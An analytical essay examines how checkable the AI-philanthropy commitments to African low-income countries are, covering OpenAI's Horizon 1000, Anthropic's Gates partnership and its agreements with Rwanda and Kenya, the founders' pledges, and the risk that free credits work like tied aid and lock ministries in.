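African countries want multinationals to pay tax where they do business instead of in tax havens, according to Fabricius (2026) in *Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax*, an analysis for the Institute for Security Studies. Negotiators of the UN global tax treaty have published drafts of a framework convention and two protocols, one on income from services sold across borders and one on settling tax disputes. The first protocol covers digital services, and the schedule allows nine negotiating sessions over three years, according to Bajpai (2026) in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*.

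The campaign groups following the talks are optimistic. In September 2026, about a year before the deadline, Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) said the talks were moving quickly. The Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025) calls them "the biggest shakeup in history to global tax rules". Fabricius is more cautious and says negotiators have yet to resolve fundamental differences.

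The protocol on services could let a country tax payments to a foreign company that has no office there. The easiest method is withholding. When a Malawian pays for a subscription, the bank would keep a few per cent and pass it to the revenue authority, and the company would not have to register. Withholding by banks would miss payments made with foreign cards or through an app store, unless the store had to withhold too.

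Existing treaties may prevent some countries from taxing foreign technology companies. These companies often sell through subsidiaries in Ireland, for example, and a country that has agreed not to tax Irish companies without a local base could not simply start doing so. Some governments therefore want the convention to require its members to renegotiate older treaties, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*.

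The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, but it cannot stop other countries from signing. It has income tax treaties with only four African countries, none of them low-income, so few treaties limit a low-income government's ability to tax an American company that sells directly into its market. The United States can, however, threaten tariffs against countries that use the new rules. A joint convention would offer some protection, because punishing a hundred countries at once is harder than punishing a single country such as Kenya.

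The convention could raise a lot of revenue for low-income countries, but mostly from industries other than AI. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sells billions of dollars' worth of minerals a year, and a rule that stopped mining companies from shifting profits abroad would raise far more for its government than any tax on chatbots.

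## What the companies have committed and whether it can be checked

A UN convention may one day help Rwanda and Malawi tax foreign AI companies, but for now the companies decide what to give. Several have announced programmes for Africa since 2024. The announcements are hard to compare because a single total can combine cash, free use of the company's own product, staff time and a partner's money.

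### What makes a promise checkable

A measurable commitment has a named giver, an amount, named recipients, a deadline and public reporting. It is stronger if missing it has a consequence. For example, OpenAI could promise to pay $10 million in cash to the health ministries of Rwanda and Malawi by the end of 2028, to publish every six months a list of the clinics using the money, and to give any amount still unpaid at the deadline to the Global Fund. A journalist in Lilongwe could check every part of that, which would be hard to do with a general promise to improve health care in Africa.

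Starting in July 2023, the White House persuaded 16 companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, mostly on safety and security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model parameters from theft.

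A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its word, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish anything, and there are good reasons to keep defences against theft secret. A high score does not show that the promise changed anything either, since a company might have done the same without it. Wang and colleagues recommend specific commitments that state what would count as evidence, with a public report after a set period, such as six months.

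Promises to poor countries should be easier to check than promises about security, because publishing a list of clinics that use a tool doesn't help hackers. The table applies the test to the main commitments by OpenAI, Anthropic and the people who run them, and to the companies' joint pledge in New Delhi. None of these promises includes a penalty for falling short.

| Commitment | Amount | Low-income countries named | Deadline | Reporting so far |
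|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon 1000 (OpenAI and Gates Foundation) | $50 million, split not stated | Rwanda | 2028 | No count of clinics by July 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | None | None stated | Updates on plans |
| Anthropic and Gates Foundation | $200 million | None | 2030 | Intention to publish, no dates |
| ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda | No sum | Rwanda | None for results | First-year results, from the partners |
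| Anthropic's agreement with Rwanda | No sum | Rwanda | February 2029 | No outside review |
| Anthropic's declaration with Kenya | No known sum | None | None known | None known |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | 80% of their shares | None | None known | None required |
| New Delhi commitments | No money | None | None known | No known report |

Rwanda is the only one of the 25 low-income countries in the table.

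### A thousand clinics by 2028

Horizon 1000 comes closest to passing. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation committed $50 million "in funding, technology, and technical support" to reach 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026). They are starting in Rwanda and will add Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria later, Medical Device Network reports. The three later countries are all middle-income, so the partners could meet their target with most of the clinics outside low-income countries.

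Rwanda planned to test the technology in more than 50 clinics first, according to Africanews (2026). In July 2026, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still described the 1,000 clinics as a plan and gave no count of clinics reached. If 50 clinics now use the tools, the partners have to add nearly 40 a month to reach 1,000 by the end of 2028, or more than 70 a month if "by 2028" means the start of that year. Quarterly counts would show within a few months whether either pace is realistic.

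It also matters how much of the $50 million, or $50,000 per clinic, is cash. In the Kenyan trial at Penda Health, the AI model cost $0.04 per patient, so a clinic with 10,000 visits a year would use about $1,200 worth of AI in three years. If paid in cash, the rest could cover computers, batteries, an internet connection and training, which most rural clinics lack. If most of the $50,000 came as credits for OpenAI's models, the clinic would have enough for over a million patients but might still lack a computer.

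OpenAI says it will measure success by "what meaningfully improves care for patients" and the people who treat them, but it has not said which improvement it will measure or what the starting level is. It should choose the measure in advance, because in the Kenyan trial clinicians' notes improved but patients did not clearly do better. Language is another risk. Courthouse News' *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* reports that digital experts worry the tools will work in English, which few Rwandans speak.

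### Credits from Anthropic, cash from the Gates Foundation

In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a four-year partnership worth $200 million. *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid* (George, 2026) reports that Anthropic's half consists of technical support and usage credits (prepaid use of Claude), while the foundation supplies the grants and programme expertise. Anthropic's contribution is therefore worth about $25 million a year, none of it in cash.

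A credit usually costs the company less than its face value. If the computing behind a dollar of Claude use costs Anthropic 50 cents, $100 million in credits costs it $50 million. The recipient may also value the credits at less than face value, because a ministry can't use them to hire a nurse or buy a cheaper model from someone else. But the technical support could be worth more than it costs, because engineers who know these systems well are scarce in Kigali, and a ministry with cash might not find any to hire.

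Some of the $200 million will be spent in the United States on school tutoring, career guidance and portable records of workers' skills. The education work also covers sub-Saharan Africa and India. The largest part is for health in low- and middle-income countries, where Anthropic plans to help governments use their health data and to search for vaccines and treatments for polio, human papillomavirus (HPV) and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. Anthropic does not say how much any country will receive. Even if Anthropic's entire half of the money went to low-income countries, they would receive about three cents per person a year.

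The public goods are the easiest part to check. Anthropic promised to release the first education benchmarks and data sets in 2026, and it plans to publish tests and crop data for farming. Anyone could use these, including Anthropic's competitors. The partners also intend to publish the African-language data they collect.

Most of the identifiable cash comes from the Gates Foundation. In September it said it would spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years, with 40% for education, 40% for health, 10% for farming and 10% for foundational work such as language data, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). Part of the education money is for American classrooms, and it is unclear whether the $1 billion includes the foundation's share of the deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. At $500 million a year, the plan is about 20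 times Anthropic's yearly contribution. The foundation has also pledged up to $7.5 million over three years for an AI Scaling Hub in Rwanda. That is a small sum, but the giver, recipient, maximum and period are all clear.

A company that announces a joint programme gets credit for the full amount, so each partner should publish its own share, listing cash and credits separately.

### Agreements with Rwanda and Kenya

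Anthropic's first programme in Rwanda began in November 2025 with ALX, an African technology training company. Its main product is Chidi, a tutor that runs on Claude and answers learners with guiding questions. The partners planned to train up to 2,000 educators and some civil servants, and to give graduates a year's access to Claude, according to the Rwandan Ministry of Education's *ALX, Anthropic, and The Government of Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative*. Tech Labari's *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative* reports that Anthropic pays for Chidi's use of its models, while Rwanda provides access to schools but no money.

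This costs Anthropic little. Claude's standard paid plan is $20 a month, so a year's access for 2,000 graduates would be worth at most $480,000 at list price. The tutor's early use, 1,100 conversations and over 4,000 chats in two days, would have cost around $40 if each chat used 2,000 tokens of a model priced at $5 per million tokens. The cost could grow a great deal, since Anthropic says Chidi will reach all of ALX's more than 200,000 learners. Most of them live outside Rwanda, many in middle-income countries.

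ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda reported the first-year results of their AI learning partnership on 30 November 2026 (Whitehead, 2026). Reporting within about a year of launch puts this programme ahead of the others in the table. TechArena (2025) described it as one of Africa's largest uses of AI in education, but the numbers of teachers trained and chats held would not show whether pupils learned more. To show that, the partners would need to compare pupils whose teachers took the course with similar pupils whose teachers did not, as in the Sierra Leone trial, and let an outsider set the tests.

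In February 2026 Anthropic extended the relationship with a three-year memorandum of understanding, an agreement that usually creates few legal duties. It covers health, education and government software. Anthropic will support Rwanda's plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce deaths from malaria and childbirth, and will give government developers Claude, training and credits. These are the right problems, but Anthropic has not said how many deaths it expects to help prevent or how anyone would separate its contribution from that of vaccines and bed nets.

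Sofi (2026) writes in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda’s Government. But Who is Accountable?* that no parliament, international body or civil society group had to review the deal, because no such requirement exists for commercial AI partnerships of this kind. One observer quoted by Devex, however, calls the deal "a positive step in building capacity in Africa". Both can be right, since a ministry can learn a lot from an agreement even if its citizens can't inspect it.

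Kenya's September 2026 joint declaration with Anthropic is vaguer. It covers AI skills, research, safety and public-sector uses, according to Nyambura's *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) describes it as a cooperation framework and notes that Anthropic had named Kenya in its threat report days earlier. Kenya is a middle-income country, so the declaration can't count as a commitment to the poorest countries.

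### The largest sums have no recipients

The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion is 500 times the size of Horizon 1000. It is for curing diseases and for resilience to AI's dangers, and includes part of the first year's $1 billion. The foundation's first health priority is Alzheimer's disease, according to Taylor. Alzheimer's mostly affects old people, but about half the people in low-income countries are under 20. A second priority is to open up scientific data for researchers everywhere.

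Malaria and tuberculosis would fit best in the foundation's third health programme, which covers underfunded diseases that kill many people and begins with a workshop for AI researchers and disease experts. If the foundation set aside 10% of the first $1 billion for diseases of low-income countries, the $100 million would be four times Anthropic's yearly share of its Gates partnership. This commitment would also replace a general aim with a figure that outsiders could check within a year.

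Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, Fortune reported in October 2026, citing the company's filing to go public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that staff had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match those donations.

The founders' pledge could become far larger than anything in the agreements with Rwanda. If each founder held 1.5% of a company worth $500 billion, the pledges would come to $42 billion. A tenth of that, spread over 20 years, would give low-income countries $210 million a year. But the founders have not promised low-income countries any share, and they could keep the pledge in full by giving everything to American universities or AI safety research. Under the share structure in the filing, they can also give away the shares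 without losing control of the company. The pledge would become measurable if they published a yearly list of what they had given and to whom, and set a minimum for low-income countries.

### What the companies signed in New Delhi

At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Indian firms such as Sarvam and leading global companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Fortune (2026) reported that they agreed to publish anonymous, aggregated information on how people use their systems and to improve testing in different languages and cultural settings. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* says the usage data should help governments plan for AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity.

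Both subjects matter to low-income countries, and information costs little to share. But Bhatia and colleagues describe the language commitment as nonbinding, and no company appears to have published a report under either commitment in the nine months since the summit. Some companies were already releasing usage data. Anthropic's Economic Index, for instance, compared countries' use of Claude in September 2025, five months before the summit, so another edition would be welcome but would be weak evidence that the pledge had any effect.

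A company could also comply without publishing anything useful to Niger. Usage statistics often leave out countries with few users, partly to protect privacy, and most of those countries are poor. A useful report would cover all 25 low-income countries, grouping the smallest if necessary, and would include scores on tests in Chichewa, Amharic, Hausa and other widely spoken languages.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

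The big technology companies announce much larger sums, but many of these are investments on which they expect a return. Microsoft said in February 2026 that it was on course to invest $50 billion in the Global South by the end of the decade. It had already announced $17.5 billion for India alone. Amazon's cloud business plans to spend about $1.7 billion in South Africa by 2029. Neither India nor South Africa is a low-income country, though data centres there may serve customers in poorer neighbours. Even so, a company shouldn't count a data centre it owns as a donation.

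Their philanthropic programmes are smaller. Google announced $37 million for AI in Africa in July 2025, including $25 million for food security and $3 million for the Masakhane language researchers. Its education grants were for Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, none of which is a low-income country. Microsoft has promised more than $4 billion over five years, in cash and its own technology, to schools, colleges and nonprofits worldwide through its Elevate programme. Amazon has offered up to $100 million in cloud credits over five years to organisations that build education tools. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon has reserved a share for the poorest countries.

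Meta's most useful contribution may be 2Africa, a 45,000-kilometre undersea internet cable built by a group of companies that Meta leads. It lands in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Madagascar, Mozambique and Somalia, all low-income, as well as in many richer countries. Meta wants more people on Facebook and WhatsApp, but the cable also gives local operators more capacity and usually lower wholesale prices. In 2022 Meta also released a free translation model for 200 languages, including dozens of African ones.

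### How the gifts compare with revenue

The table uses 2025 revenue, except for Microsoft, whose figure covers the financial year that ended in June 2025, and Anthropic, whose figure is the yearly rate it reached in April 2026. The first row is based on the assumption that OpenAI contributes half of Horizon 1000, spread over two years, because OpenAI has not published its share.

| Programme | Value per year | What the company gives | Company revenue | Share of revenue |
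|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon 1000, half of it | $12.5 million | Cash, technology and support, in unknown proportions | About $13 billion | 0.1% |
| Anthropic's half of the Gates partnership | $25 million | Credits and technical support | About $30 billion | 0.08% |
| Google's African package, if spent in one year | $37 million | Mostly grants | About $400 billion | 0.009% |
| Microsoft Elevate, worldwide | $800 million | Cash and technology | $282 billion | 0.28% |
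| Amazon's education credits, worldwide | $20 million | Credits | About $717 billion | 0.003% |

Anthropic's yearly contribution equals about seven hours of its revenue. Comparing contributions with revenue is a little unfair to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both spent more than they earned in 2025, and the table doesn't include every gift a company makes. But even if the true totals were five times larger, only Microsoft would be giving more than 1% of its revenue, and its programme is not aimed at poor countries.

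The sums are also tiny compared with the aid that rich governments have withdrawn. Horizon 1000 began about a year after the Trump administration closed USAID, the main American aid agency (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). The United States used to spend around $12 billion a year on global health, nearly 500 times the yearly value of Horizon 1000. Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, said that greater efficiency through AI can't make up for those cuts (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

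### What the companies can say in reply

The companies' best answer is that their technology could do more good than their grants, so grants are the wrong measure. A good free chatbot may be worth more to a teacher in Niger than any pilot project, and a new malaria drug would be worth more than all the programmes in the tables.

A rough calculation shows that the point about access could already be true. If 32% of the roughly 740 million people in low-income countries are online and 0.7% of those use a chatbot, there are about 1.7 million users. If each gets $5 of benefit a month, which is a guess, the total is about $100 million a year, four times Anthropic's yearly contribution to the Gates partnership. If 5% of people online used one, the total would be around $700 million. At $1 a month and present usage, it would be only $20 million. The average owner in the Kenyan business trial gained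 nothing from AI advice, which is a reason not to assume a high figure.

These gains would also go to people already online, and the other two thirds would get none directly. Bill Gates wrote in the foundation's 2026 report that companies left to the market will build the most capable tools first for those most able to pay. Anthropic accepts much of this, describing its work with the foundation as extending AI's benefits "in areas where markets alone will not."

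New medicines are the stronger half of the reply. HPV causes cervical cancer, which kills about 350,000 people a year, some 90% of them in low- and middle-income countries. A treatment that prevented 1% of those deaths would save more than 3,000 lives a year. But the lack of a remedy was not why most of these women died. Companies have sold a vaccine against HPV since 2006, and it has taken many years to reach girls in poor countries.

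In 2011 Rwanda became the first country in Africa to offer the HPV vaccine nationwide, after the manufacturer, Merck, agreed to supply it free for three years and at a reduced price afterwards. Agnes Binagwaho, then Rwanda's health minister, and her colleagues reported that about 93% of eligible girls received all three doses in the first year. The offer had a named giver and recipient, a set period and, unlike most AI credits, terms for supply after the free period.

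An AI company could similarly promise now that any drug its systems discover will be available to low-income countries under free licences, so that generic manufacturers can copy it. This would cost almost nothing today and very little later, because drug companies earn hardly any of their profits in these countries. Without such a promise, poor countries can only hope to benefit from new medicines a decade or more from now. Anthropic says only that its work could shorten the early stages of development, and the clinical trials that follow take years.

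### Free tools and tied aid

For decades after the Second World War, rich countries often gave aid that the recipient had to spend on the donor's goods, which economists call tied aid. A country might get a loan for tractors and have to buy them from the lender's factories. The OECD estimated that tied aid raised the cost of projects by 15–30%, and spent years pressing its members to stop.

George argues that AI programmes could revive the practice without requiring anyone to buy anything. A ministry accepts free credits and builds its forms, records and staff training around one company's model. When the credits run out, it can legally leave, but it would have to rebuild the system and retrain the staff. Her example is Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic's public announcement does not cover how it will handle data, what Claude will cost after the credits end or what rights Rwanda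 has if it wants to leave.

The service for 100,000 nurses and teachers described earlier would use 1.2 trillion tokens a year, which would cost $84,000 on a basic model and $6 million on a stronger one priced at $5 per million tokens. A ministry that got used to the stronger model for free would have to find the $6 million, cut use or move to a worse model if it stopped being free.

Switching suppliers is easier with AI than it was with tractors. Programs can usually send the same question to a different company's model with small changes, prices have fallen fast, and good open-weight models are free to download. Credits don't prevent a ministry from using a rival's product either, as George accepts. Gates Foundation staff have said that the foundation released its language data openly partly because governments feared being locked in. The greater risk of lock-in comes from what is built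 around the model, such as software that connects Claude to patient records or instructions that nobody has tested on another model.

Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have all published draft AI policies since January 2025 that treat dependence on American technology companies as a threat, according to iAfrica. Kenya also signed its declaration with Anthropic. The two positions can be consistent, because a government can want to work with a foreign company and still want better terms.

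The other half of George's objection concerns data, and her main example is a deal between governments. Kenya and the United States have agreed a five-year health programme worth about $2.5 billion, with up to $1.6 billion from the United States. In return, Kenya would share aggregated health data and give American officials access to its health information systems. Kenya's Court of Appeal temporarily allowed the government to proceed on 9 October 2026, and a further hearing on the legal challenge was due on 30 October.

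Uganda, a low-income country, has agreed to more. For seven years, American officials will have direct access to nine of its national health databases as they are updated, including one that holds patients' electronic records, according to ProPublica reporting that George cites. The shared data should be aggregated and stripped of names. By August, 34 countries had signed health agreements with the United States. American senators asked whether companies could get the data to train AI, and they have had no public answer. A State Department spokesperson said that neither the government nor private companies receive information that identifies patients.

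These agreements show that a donor can ask for data it would otherwise have to pay for, and that a government that needs the money for HIV drugs is in a weak position to refuse. A health ministry that accepts both American aid and an American company's AI should therefore keep the two contracts separate and publish both. The agreements are not evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has taken anyone's health records.

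An exit plan would remove much of the objection and cost the company little. Rwanda could ask Anthropic to:

- fix a maximum price for at least two years after the credits end, as Merck did in effect with its vaccine;
- hand over all data, instructions and connecting software in a form that other models can use;
- agree not to train on government data without written permission;
- help test the main services on a rival or open-weight model once a year.

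A company that refused the last item would be telling the ministry something about why the credits were free.

### Mission or commercial interest?

The one clear result of the mission statements is the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a duty to humanity, so when it restructured in 2025 it had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who protect charitable assets. The nonprofit ended up with about a quarter of the company. An ordinary start-up would not have had a foundation with $25 billion to promise. So far, though, the mission has not directed that money to Burundi or Niger.

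The country programmes are harder to credit to the companies' missions, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google run similar ones, with training, credits and grants, and Cisco has taught networking skills in poor countries since the late 1990s. Companies do this because it wins goodwill, trains future customers and builds relationships with governments. American foreign policy also encourages such programmes, since Washington needs partners in Africa to carry out its AI plans, "starting with Kenya", as Munga (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, puts it.

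Success in Rwanda would be a good advertisement for Anthropic to richer governments, because Rwanda has an AI strategy, an efficient government and a president who likes to present it as a technology hub. Direct sales can't explain the company's interest. A chatbot company might earn a few hundred thousand dollars a year from individual subscribers in a country that poor, less than it costs to employ a handful of engineers. Anthropic signed its agreement eight months before it filed to sell shares to the public.

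Anthropic's prospectus also gives some indication of its motives. In *Why does Anthropic’s S-1 say almost nothing about the future of education?*, Sadki (2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors Claude will transform drug discovery, and that it runs its own molecular biology laboratory and has bought a biotech company. Its search for a pre-eclampsia treatment will therefore also build skills it can sell to drug companies. Education hardly appears in the prospectus, so the tutoring work in Rwanda looks more like charity or publicity than part of the business.

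Commercial interest, broadly understood, explains most of what the companies have done in particular countries. The exceptions are the work on diseases that few paying customers have and the founders' personal pledges, which cost them substantial sums and which no investor asked for. These exceptions probably indicate that some people at the companies sincerely believe in the mission statements.

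A company that wants customers can still do some good, and Meta's cable will be just as useful in Mozambique whatever Meta's reasons. Motive matters most when a programme stops benefiting the company. A company that is in Rwanda mainly for publicity has little reason to stay once press coverage ends, or to start in Burundi, where there would be less to show. The company could offer better evidence of its intentions by giving a low-income government cash it could spend even on a competitor's model.
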